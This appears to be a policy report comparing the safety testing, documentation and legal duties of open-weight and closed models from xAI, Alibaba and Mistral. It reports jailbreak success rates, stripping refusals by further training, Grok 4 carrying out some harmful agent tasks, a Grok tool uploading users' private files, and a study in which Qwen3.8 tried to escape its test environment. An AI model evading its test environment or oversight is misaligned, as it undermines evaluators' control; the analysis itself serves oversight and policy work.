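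According to the model card, last updated six weeks after the launch, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests, and no more than about 1% when testers added jailbreaks. It did worse on AgentHarm, complying with 14% of the harmful tasks. With safeguards removed, it scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions on which human experts score 22%. xAI responded by adding filters for biological and chemical weapons, and judged the overall risk low.

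The good refusal figures are for the model running with its system prompt. xAI writes that putting the refusal policy in that prompt "greatly reduces" the rate of harmful answers, but it doesn't give the rate without the prompt. If xAI ever releases the Grok 4 weights, people who download them will need that rate.

Microsoft's tests also give some reason to doubt the figures for the served model. Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud, and Microsoft's *Grok 4* reports that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than others the company had evaluated.

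#### Later cards

xAI tested its next model, a programming assistant, before release, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). In September it reused its refusal test for xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and again judged the risk low.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, has more on how the safeguards work. The company trained the model on examples of good responses to both harmless and harmful requests. It trained the input filters partly on "production data", meaning material from its live service, and had Grok attack them with known tricks. So xAI does learn from the months in which it serves a model. But what it learns this way goes into filters, and those stay on its servers when it releases the weights.

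xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes April 2026 tests covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The emphasis changed in July, when the company was pitching Grok 4.5 mainly as a tool for coding and office tasks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The stated primary purpose of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is to detail what the model can do.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) has the same purpose, with 21 pages on capabilities and 11 on safety, but it contains far more safety results than the Grok 4 card did.

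| Measure | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% (rounded) | 0.93% |
| Harmful agent tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 14% | Not reported |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks that worked | Not reported | 3.9% |
| Long jailbreaks that worked | Not reported | 1.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60% (text questions only) | 67.4% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 87% | 90.0% |
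| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP) | 79% | 90.1% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 1.9% (after a change in scoring) |

Grok 4.6's test in the first row includes requests with well-hidden intent, so its result there doesn't mean that it refuses less. The last row doesn't show a huge gain in honesty, because the newer scoring no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

Comparisons with Grok 4.5 are more reliable because both models were run on the same tests. The success rate of standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but the success rate on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The model also failed slightly more of the self-harm tests. SpaceXAI deserves some credit for publishing the results that got worse.

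Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe requests in an internal test of biology questions that are not malicious but could help a weapons project. This rate may be close to that of the weights alone, because the test appears in a part of the model card where, unless otherwise stated, xAI ran everything without its production safeguards. If that applied here, the refusals came from training, and a downloaded copy would start with the same rate. The card has no such figure for openly malicious requests.

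Some customers may be using Grok 4.6 without the filters, which run only "on some deployment surfaces". The card doesn't specify which ones.

The company launched Grok 4.7 in September, with safety improvements according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. A search found no model card for it. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), and no later report of its release has turned up. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI claims to publish detailed model cards for each of its "frontier models", which presumably no longer include models it has replaced.

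### A framework built around servers

xAI's safety framework, in the version of 30 December 2025, deals with two kinds of danger: people misusing a model, and a model escaping human control. It gives most attention to catastrophes, which it defines, following Californian law, as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The framework sets two numerical thresholds for deploying a system:

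- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

The second threshold is very lenient, since Grok 4 would have met it while lying in 43% of cases. xAI plans to add thresholds for other tests and may already have done so. In the Grok 4.6 card, it claims to be below its thresholds for "dual-use knowledge", but the December framework has no such threshold.

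For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with outside experts to identify the steps where a model's help would matter most. These steps include planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, acquiring materials and carrying out laboratory methods. Filters check conversations for these topics and replace the answer with a short refusal. For cyberattacks, xAI relied only on the model's general refusals at the time, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. By August 2026 it had added safeguards specific to cyberattacks on some services.

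The required safeguards are safety training, standing instructions and filters. Only the safety training is in the weights, and the other two rely on servers. In an emergency, xAI may cut off the accounts involved or shut the system down, but these measures also rely on servers and don't work on a downloaded copy. xAI could still call the police and review what went wrong.

A model could therefore meet the first threshold on xAI's servers but exceed it when downloaded and run without the filters. Suppose the model answers 15% of restricted questions without filters, and the filters block 80% of those answers. The served model would then answer 3%, below the 5% limit, while the downloaded copy would answer 15%, three times the limit.

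The framework's opening paragraph mentions the "release" of models, but the document has no rule about publishing weights. The closest passage is about limiting access, for instance by giving only trusted partners the full version of a risky model. Another passage commits xAI to encrypting its weights and controlling who can access them, so that a "motivated non-state actor" can't steal them.

That last commitment is in tension with releasing old models, since anyone who downloads the weights gets the same files a thief would. The two policies are compatible if weights become safe enough to share over time. The framework should then include a test for when that has happened, but it doesn't, and xAI seems to go by the model's age instead.

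### The July 2025 repair

In the week that xAI launched Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI apologised, then found related problems in Grok 4, which Nolan describes. When asked its surname, the model searched the web, found a meme about the first incident and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject.

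xAI fixed these problems by rewriting the standing instructions and posting the changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Such a repair takes effect with each user's next conversation and leaves the weights as they were.

The repair can't reach a downloaded copy, which receives only the instructions its owner provides. xAI helped by publishing its new instructions on GitHub, where owners can copy them. But an owner has to know about the problem first, and the Grok 2 download page doesn't link to the new instructions. xAI also wrote them for its own products and its newest model.

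Downloaded copies can also be free of faults that the server introduces. The surname problem came from web search, which a copy of the weights doesn't have unless the owner adds it. The source of a fault will matter if xAI releases the weights of Grok 3, which was probably the model behind the first incident. If bad instructions caused the outburst, the weights may be fine, but if training contributed, every downloaded copy will have the same tendency, and xAI should say so when it releases them.

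In July 2026, users discovered that running Grok Build, xAI's programming assistant, in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user watched it upload passwords, photos and private keys. xAI disabled the feature and published the program's code (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*), and Musk promised to delete the uploaded data. Publishing the code was a safety measure in this case because programmers can read it to see what the tool sends, whereas they can't inspect a model's weights in the same way.

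### Do old weights need less safety work?

The best defence of xAI's practice is that an outdated model adds little danger. Someone who wants help with a crime will use the most capable model available, so releasing a worse one changes nothing if better ones are already free to download. Safety work on it would then be wasted.

This can be put more exactly. For a harmful task $i$, let $g_i$ be how much the newly released model helps and $b_i$ how much the best model that people could already download helps. The help that the release adds is

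$$\Delta_i = \max(0,\; g_i - b_i)$$

If the new model is worse at every harmful task, $\Delta_i$ is zero throughout, however dangerous the model might look in isolation.

The argument is probably right about skilled misuse of Grok 2. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* names four Chinese model families as leaders among open models at the time, including Qwen3, which had been available for four months under a freer licence. Grok 2 is also hard to run because it needs eight large graphics processors, and few people seem to have done so. Its page lists seven retrained versions, compared with the 113,000 that Jordamøn counted for Qwen, and no hosting company listed there serves it.

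The argument depends on a comparison that xAI hasn't published. General rankings reflect coding, mathematics and user preferences, and a model can trail on all of those and still lead on one dangerous task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok 2 scored 20% on hacking exercises against a rival's 30%, but 40% on virology questions against the rival's 35%. Releasing Grok 2 would then make more virology capability available, even though the rival looks better overall. No safety assessment published with the release contains real scores for this comparison.

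It also covers only one kind of harm. A small company might put Grok 2 behind a customer chatbot, and a distressed customer might ask it about suicide. The customer would then depend on Grok 2's response, and better models elsewhere wouldn't help. The same applies to privacy. According to xAI, every Grok except the first was trained partly on data from users, and the training data may incidentally include personal information. Language models can reproduce passages from their training text, so if Grok 2 has memorised someone's private details, it could reveal them, and the existence of other models wouldn't reduce that harm.

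A release can't be undone, but this matters less for Grok 2 than it seems to, though critics often treat it as decisive. People will find better ways to use old weights, with new tools and further training, but they can do the same with rival models, so Grok 2 would usually stay behind. Permanence matters most if xAI misjudged how Grok 2 compared with those models on the day of release, and because xAI couldn't then correct the mistake, it has good reason to check beforehand.

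If a determined user can train away a model's refusals, extra refusal training on an old model does little to stop that user. That is a point in xAI's favor, but it also strengthens the case for testing what the model can do without its refusals.

Releasing Grok 3's weights would be harder to justify than releasing Grok 2's. xAI says it began training both Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024, so the two may share much of their early training, and Grok 4 beat human experts on virology questions. Some of that ability surely came from later training that Grok 3 didn't get, but people could do such training themselves, starting from the Grok 3 weights. The long delay has helped xAI's argument, though, because Alibaba and Mistral have released much stronger open models since Musk made his promise, including Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and Large 4.

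### Evidence that would settle it

The argument makes a prediction that people can still test, because Grok 2 and the Qwen3 models remain available for download. A tester would have to:

1. Choose the strongest open models that were available before Grok 2's release in August 2025. Later models don't bear on whether that decision was sound.
2. Train the refusals out of Grok 2 and each rival, using the same examples and the same amount of computing, in a secure setting.
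3. Run all of them on the tests that xAI already uses for biology, chemistry and hacking, with the same tools.
4. Compare the results task by task, without averaging them.

Small gaps wouldn't mean much. Cybench has only 40 exercises, so if two models each have a 20% chance of solving any one of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{40}} \approx 0.09$$

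or 9 percentage points. A gap of 15 points could easily be luck. Comparing the models exercise by exercise would narrow the margin somewhat, and repeated runs would help too.

xAI's argument would hold for skilled misuse if Grok 2 trailed clearly on every test. If it led clearly on any of them, the company should have removed the relevant knowledge or withheld the weights. The chatbot and privacy problems would need separate tests, one to measure how often Grok 2 gives harmful answers with no standing instructions and another to check whether personal details can be extracted from it.

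Outsiders can run this comparison only after a release. xAI already has the Grok 3 weights and could run it before anyone else downloads them.

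## Laws and pledges that treat open and closed models differently

xAI can mostly decide for itself whether to test Grok 3 before releasing its weights, but laws and signed pledges limit such decisions at all three companies. The EU's AI Act, which has the most detailed rules, sets fewer requirements for some open models than for closed ones, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

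### What EU law requires below the threshold

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rules cover any company, wherever it is based, that offers such a model in the EU, even as a free download. The table draws on these guidelines and the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026.

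| Duty | Closed model | Open model with a qualifying licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
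| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

These rules do not require safety tests for models without systemic risk, whether open or closed. But the provider of a closed model must record any tests it ran and show regulators the results on request. This gives companies a reason to document their closed models more carefully, although the public may never see the documents.

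Lawmakers justified the exemption partly by arguing that an open release is already transparent. For safety, it is only partly transparent, because anyone can test the downloaded weights, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found. The European Commission makes a similar point about training data, which is why providers of open models still have to publish a summary of it. The same reasoning would support a duty to publish safety tests.

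### Open weights that probably don't qualify

Under the guidelines, a downloadable model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence allows only research use, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Apache 2.0 has no such terms, so Qwen3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen4-35B-A3B should pass this part of the test. Mistral can also sell hosted access to Large 3, because optional paid services don't disqualify a model that people can freely download.

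Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and Large 4 probably both fail, because larger companies that sell either model as a service need a separate licence. The Grok 2 licence bans using the model to develop other large AI models. The guidelines accept proportionate restrictions for safety, but this ban looks commercial.

Each company's newest large open model therefore probably has to meet the same documentation duties as a closed one, even without systemic risk. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently.

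### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate of training compute $C$ is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how the weights should change. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In the large models compared here, they are a small part of the total.

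For Large 3, with 41 billion active parameters, the number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is

$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 41 \times 10^{9}} \approx 41 \text{ trillion}$$

The table repeats the calculation for other models. Its last column assumes 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gave for Qwen3-Max.

| Model | Status | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach $10^{25}$ | Compute with 36 trillion tokens |
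|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | 41 billion | 41 trillion | $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight | 49 billion | 34 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | 71 billion | 23 trillion | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Open-weight | 95 billion | 18 trillion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

The companies are not known to have disclosed the token count for any of these four models. Both large Qwen models would comfortably exceed the threshold if Alibaba used at least as much text as it did for Qwen3-Max. The open one would exceed it by more, because the closed one, Qwen4-Max, activates 25% fewer parameters, according to TecAdmin. The two Mistral models are too close to the threshold to tell whether they exceed it.

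For Qwen3-Max, by contrast, Alibaba disclosed the number of training tokens but not the number of active parameters. The model would exceed the threshold if it had more than about 46 billion active parameters, which is less than 5% of its total of over a trillion.

The formula probably underestimates the legal total. It leaves out some of the computing needed to process long texts. The Commission also counts later training and the computing used to generate private training data, including data the company throws away. If a company generates 100 practice answers and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computing used for all 100. Companies may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, a margin wider than the gap between Large 3 and the threshold in the last column.

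A company that expects its model to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training isn't finished. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but not by citing its safeguards, so good filters on a closed model don't exempt it.

### Enforcement and the later deadline for old models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a company to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover both open and closed models, though a recall can't reach copies people have already downloaded.

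Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its pretraining through all of the developer's later versions. This helps xAI, which publishes weights long after it begins serving a model. xAI released Grok 2's weights in late August 2025, but the model keeps the 2027 deadline if Europeans could already use it through X in 2024. Grok 3 would keep it too, even if xAI released its weights now.

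Mistral's open Large 3 and closed Medium 3.1 may also have different deadlines. Large 3 came out in December 2025, after the rules began to apply. If Medium 3.1 comes from the same pretraining as Medium 3, which launched in May 2025, Mistral has until 2027 to document it, and the closed model would have lighter duties than the open one for now.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks of released weights

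Companies can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed Mistral as a full signatory. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Alibaba was not on the list.

Alibaba hasn't signed but has the same legal duties. It must show in some other way that it meets them and can expect more questions from regulators. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright. xAI's signature on the safety chapter doesn't prove that any Grok model is above the threshold, because companies without such a model may also sign that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

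The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or further training, and to suit the way the company distributes the model.

This is much harder to achieve for an open model, whose only safeguard is its safety training. Further training undoes refusals more easily than it undoes the effects of data filtering, so the Code gives companies a reason to filter the training data for their open models first. Alibaba has described such filtering only for Qwen4-Max, which is closed.

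Companies must also make the tests realistic by trying to get as much out of a model as the people likely to misuse it could, including through further training. For models with downloadable weights, that should mean testing with the refusals removed.

The law places little responsibility on people who remove a model's safeguards. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. By the formula above, stripping the refusals from Large 4 with 10 million tokens of training would take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly a millionth of that threshold if the original training used $10^{25}$. Mistral would therefore still have the duty to plan for such changes.

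Some duties are lighter for an open model. A company has to protect a model's weights against theft only until it publishes them. It doesn't have to protect a closed model that is weaker than one people can already download. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publishing the weights can provide some of that access.

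Before the launch, the company must send regulators a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, with its test results and safeguards. If Large 4 is above the threshold, the first report was due by the hosted preview on 6 October 2026, unless a short extension applied. Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks and published the weights. If changes to a model could undermine the original safety case, the company must send an updated report before releasing the new version. Mistral only has to publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the lack of a public safety framework doesn't show that it broke the Code.

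Under the Code, a company can skip some work, such as outside evaluations, on a model that is no riskier than one it has already accepted. xAI might try this for Grok 3 by comparing it with the stronger Grok 4, which it launched one day before the Code came out. But the comparison has to include safeguards as well as ability, and a downloaded Grok 3 would lack the filters that surround Grok 4.

After release, companies must report serious incidents within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. They have no logs for downloaded copies, so they depend on news stories, police reports and what users tell them.

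### Chinese rules on public services

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have been in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public there. Providers must prevent banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state or promotion of terrorism. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities.

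Separate labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require visible marks on some AI-generated content, such as a notice on a realistic video, and hidden marks in the file's data.

These duties apply to a service whether it is built on an open or a closed model. Alibaba has to meet them for its own chatbot in China, and so does a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded Qwen weights. A German company that runs the same weights for customers in Germany is subject to EU law instead and doesn't have to register in China or add the labels Chinese law requires.

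Chinese rules can still affect the German company's copy. Alibaba may train the model to avoid banned political topics so that its own service follows the content rules, and the effects of that training remain in the downloaded weights. The rules may also help explain why Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics but none for CBRN weapons.

Research firm SemiAnalysis likewise concluded that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, according to The Indian Express. The rules don't require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks based on what a model can do, or to publish such assessments.

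China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to addressing those risks. The version current in autumn 2026 warns of models that gain permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide abilities or get around safety controls. These risks can arise in both open and closed models. But SemiAnalysis reads the framework as setting no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. On that reading, Alibaba could ignore the framework without breaking a capability-based rule.

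Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. He also describes how Z.ai, another Chinese developer, took down its public list of software flaws found by one of its models and said that future findings would go through state databases. A lack of public reports from Alibaba is therefore weak evidence that it has had no incidents with its open or closed models.

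### State laws that reach xAI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

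xAI published its current framework two days before the law took effect and used the law's definition of a catastrophe, so it evidently expected the law to apply. The Qwen and Mistral models are probably too small. By the same formula, Qwen4-Max would need 235 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, and Large 4 would need 340 trillion.

California's law does not exempt open weights, because it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. But it requires the report only for new or substantially changed models. xAI first deployed Grok 3 in February 2025, so it could argue that publishing the same weights later does not make the model new or substantially changed. If that is right, California would not require a new report on the Grok 3 weights, even though releasing them would remove every server-side safeguard.

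A search found no model card for Grok 4.7. If the model is above the law's threshold and substantially changed from Grok 4.6, the law required xAI to publish a report at launch. xAI may have published one elsewhere, or decided that the changes were too small to need one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It covers both open and closed models.

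### The Seoul and Chinese industry pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the levels of risk they consider intolerable, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels, and to publish a safety framework by a summit in France in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed separate commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance, covering areas such as safety teams, testing, data security and transparency. Both pledges are voluntary and apply whether or not a company releases a model's weights.

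| Company | Seoul pledge | Chinese pledge | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Signed | Internal test findings and a guard model; no full safety framework found |
| Mistral | Signed | Not a party | Outside testing of Large 4; no full safety framework found |
| xAI | Signed | Not a party | Draft framework in February 2025, full version that August |

xAI has the best record on the main Seoul promise. It met the deadline with a draft, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the full framework to 20 August 2025. But the framework mostly relies on safeguards that xAI runs on its own servers, so it keeps the promise better for the current Grok than for downloaded versions.

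In the Seoul pledge, Mistral promised to publish a framework by February 2025, but a search still found none. The missing framework is a clearer failure than a missing public document under the EU Code, because the pledge required publication. Mistral did arrange outside tests before it released the weights of Large 4, which fits the pledge's call to assess risks before deployment.

Alibaba's pledge is harder to judge because its promises are broader. One piece of evidence is a comparison, published by Alibaba's AI division in late September 2026, of whether models try to leave their test environment to find answers. Colville reports that Qwen3.8, a generation with open weights, made such attempts, although less readily than Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The study didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded. Alibaba disclosed this unflattering result weeks after people could download the large Qwen3.8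 model, too late to inform the decision to release the weights.

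## How much safety documentation outsiders have found

Alibaba's late disclosure about Qwen3.8 fits a wider pattern among Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these developers had released since 2021 and found a published safety result for 31 (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had one by launch day.

That count, from October 2026, includes Alibaba but not Mistral or xAI. Three other reviews help fill the gap: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index and the European Open Source AI Index. None of the four compares a company's open models with its closed ones, and some of their methods would make such a comparison misleading.

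### What SemiAnalysis counted

The Indian Express lists the nine developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The count ends on 15 September 2026 and consists of 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). For each model, the researchers recorded when it first appeared in public, its licence and whether people could download the weights. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

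A release counted only if they found a number or a substantial conclusion about that particular model. The finding could concern harmful or toxic output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A sentence saying that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety didn't count, and a result for a flagship didn't count for its smaller versions.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases (95%), and 31 had a result that met the rules. The other 13 probably had a general claim about safety but no such result. If so, the developers rarely gave even vague assurances.

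Leaving out the research models wouldn't change the share much. It would rise only to 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models.

The timing matters more for open models because their developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Of the 31 results, 22 were not available by launch. The 1.1% figure is therefore more useful for judging whether an open release was careful.

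SemiAnalysis also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max two months after the cut-off. It reported conclusions on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons for the model, but the launch coverage mentions no test of loss of control.

The report has no comparable figures for American developers. Baptista, who covered the report for Reuters, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major launches, but that can't be compared with the 3.6% rate. A count of every small or specialised American model might also produce a low rate.

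### Why a percentage is unfair to an open line

SemiAnalysis calculated rates for individual companies but warned against using them to rank companies by safety, because developers name model sizes and versions differently. The press coverage doesn't give Alibaba's rate or separate its open models from its closed ones. SemiAnalysis could separate them, since it recorded whether each model's weights were open, but the result would need to be interpreted carefully.

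Suppose a company releases an open model in four sizes, each as a base model, an assistant and a compressed assistant. That makes 12 releases. It also sells a closed model in a full and a fast version, which makes two. It tests the largest open assistant and the full closed model, and publishes both results:

| | Releases | Published results | Share with a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open line | 12 | 1 | 8% |
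| Closed line | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Open line, after three more tests | 12 | 4 | 33% |

The company at first did the same amount of testing on each line, yet its closed line looks six times better documented. After three more tests on the open line, that line has four times as many results as the closed one, but a lower percentage of its models have results. Real open lines also tend to have more model names than closed ones, because people want versions that fit their own hardware, while a company can change the hardware behind a hosted model without telling anyone.

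The effect on the total could be large. If the 857 releases came in generations of ten versions each, there would be about 86 generations. The published totals would be consistent with the 31 results all belonging to different generations, so that 36% of generations had at least one, or with all 31 belonging to just four generations, about 5%.

SemiAnalysis still had a good reason for not applying a flagship's result to its relatives. When Alibaba retrained the small Qwen3-4B, the new version was much safer than the original, even though the two were the same size. Someone who runs a small Qwen model on a laptop therefore can't rely on a test of the largest one to judge its safety.

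The strict rule suits a user who wants to know about one download, but a count by generation better shows how much testing a company publishes. To compare Alibaba's two lines, SemiAnalysis could report how many open and how many closed generations had at least one result at launch. The comparison would rest on few results, because the 31 results are spread over nine developers, an average of three to four each. One extra document could therefore change which of Alibaba's lines ranks higher.

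The researchers' findings also depend on where they looked. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B, an open model, months before it published the original version's safety rates in the technical report on Qwen3Guard. A reader who checked only the documents for the Qwen3 family would miss these rates, which are among the most exact safety figures Alibaba has published for any Qwen model.

After the period covered by the count, Alibaba published a comparison of models that try to leave their test environment (late September) and its findings on Qwen4-Max (November). Under the count's rules, Qwen4-Max would probably qualify as a release with a result at launch, but the small open Qwen4-35B-A3B probably would not, judging by its launch coverage. An updated count might therefore show a gain for the closed models, due to a single flagship.

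### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gave Alibaba, Mistral and xAI scores below 1.0 on a scale where 1.0 is a D and the maximum, 4.3, is an A+. The institute bases its grades on public material and on companies' answers to a survey, which none of the three answered. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

For the index's risk assessment section, the institute looks at each company's flagship. The table lists each company's overall score, its flagship line at the cut-off, its models outside that line, and some of the safety work it made public afterwards.

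| Company | Overall score | Flagship line on 3 June 2026 | Outside it | Published later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Closed Max models | Smaller open Qwen models | Findings on Qwen4-Max |
| xAI | 0.65 | Closed Grok models | Grok-1 and Grok 2 weights | Cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Open-weight Medium 3.5 | Closed Medium 3.1 | Shieldstral; outside tests and refusal rate for Large 4 |

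A comparison of flagships therefore compares two closed models with an open one. If Mistral did worse on risk assessment, we couldn't tell from the grade alone whether the reason was the company or the way it releases its best model.

Judging each company only by its flagship leaves out different models. At Alibaba, it leaves out the open models, which most people outside China know Qwen for. Alibaba would get credit for carefully testing a Max model even if it had never tested the models that people download. At xAI, it leaves out Grok 2, which has no card, while the cards for current Grok models improve the company's record. Mistral's Medium 3.1 was an older and weaker model by June, so leaving it out probably loses less information.

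The cut-off probably hurts Mistral most. Before June it had published almost no safety results for its main models, but by the end of October it had released a tested guard model and a refusal rate for its flagship. Its score of 0.33 fairly summarizes its public record in the spring, but shouldn't be used to judge Large 4.

The order of the scores is also a reason not to treat them as a measure of documentation. By June 2026 xAI had published a safety framework and cards for several Grok models. Alibaba had published a detailed report on its guard model, but little on its flagships and no full framework. A count of documents alone would probably have placed xAI first. The institute must have weighed other things too, so the 0.22 gap between the two companies doesn't show which one explains its testing better.

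The missing survey answers have a similar effect. A company can use the survey to report tests that it hasn't published, and it gets no credit for those tests if it doesn't respond. Alibaba, Mistral and xAI may have ignored the survey because they had nothing to report, their lawyers advised against it or they don't trust the institute, and the low scores don't show which.

### What the transparency indexes looked at

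Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, has the narrower purpose of measuring disclosure. It gives a company a point for each item on a list that the company discloses. For example, a company earns the point on web crawling if it names its crawler and explains how websites can opt out, even if the crawler collects dangerous material such as bomb-making manuals.

Some of these items still affect safety, because outsiders can't check a company's data filtering without knowing what data went in. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* found no information about crawling, and cites the technical report on the open Qwen3 family. Alibaba relied on that technical report for the closed Qwen3-Max too, so the gap probably affects both its open and closed models.

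Alibaba also scored zero on the use of customer data in training. The item requires companies to name the five largest sources of such data among their own products. Alibaba discloses only that it may use de-identified material from one product, Qwen Chat. Conversations with a hosted service may therefore help train a model that Alibaba later gives away. Real conversations contain attempted misuse, so training on them could improve an open model's refusals. It could also leave private details in weights that anyone can download. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened without knowing which models Alibaba trained on this data.

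For Mistral, the researchers assessed a closed model, Medium 3, and found no safety results. Mistral published none with the open Large 3 either, so the entry was fairly typical of the company at the time. Comparing Alibaba's entry with Mistral's reveals very little about open or closed releases, because the two companies have different publishing habits.

The European Open Source AI Index is the only one of the four that specifically covers what comes with a model download. It records separately whether the weights, data and documents are available. Its entries for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 2 show much the same gap. Both companies supply what people need to run the model but not what they would need to judge how it was made.

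A better rating in that index wouldn't necessarily mean better safety documentation. A developer could publish its training code and a long technical paper and still report no refusal rate. It could also report a refusal rate without publishing either, as xAI does in the cards for its closed models.

### From missing documents to missing work

Critics often go from "nobody found a safety report" to "the company did little safety work". Written out, the argument needs four premises:

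1. Outsiders looked for a safety result for the model and found none.
2. If the developer had published one, they would have found it.
3. If the developer had tested the model, it would have published a result.
4. If the developer did not test the model, it did little other safety work on it.

The first three premises together imply that the developer did not test the model, and adding the fourth implies a lack of safety work in general. The first premise is true of most Chinese releases, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 2.

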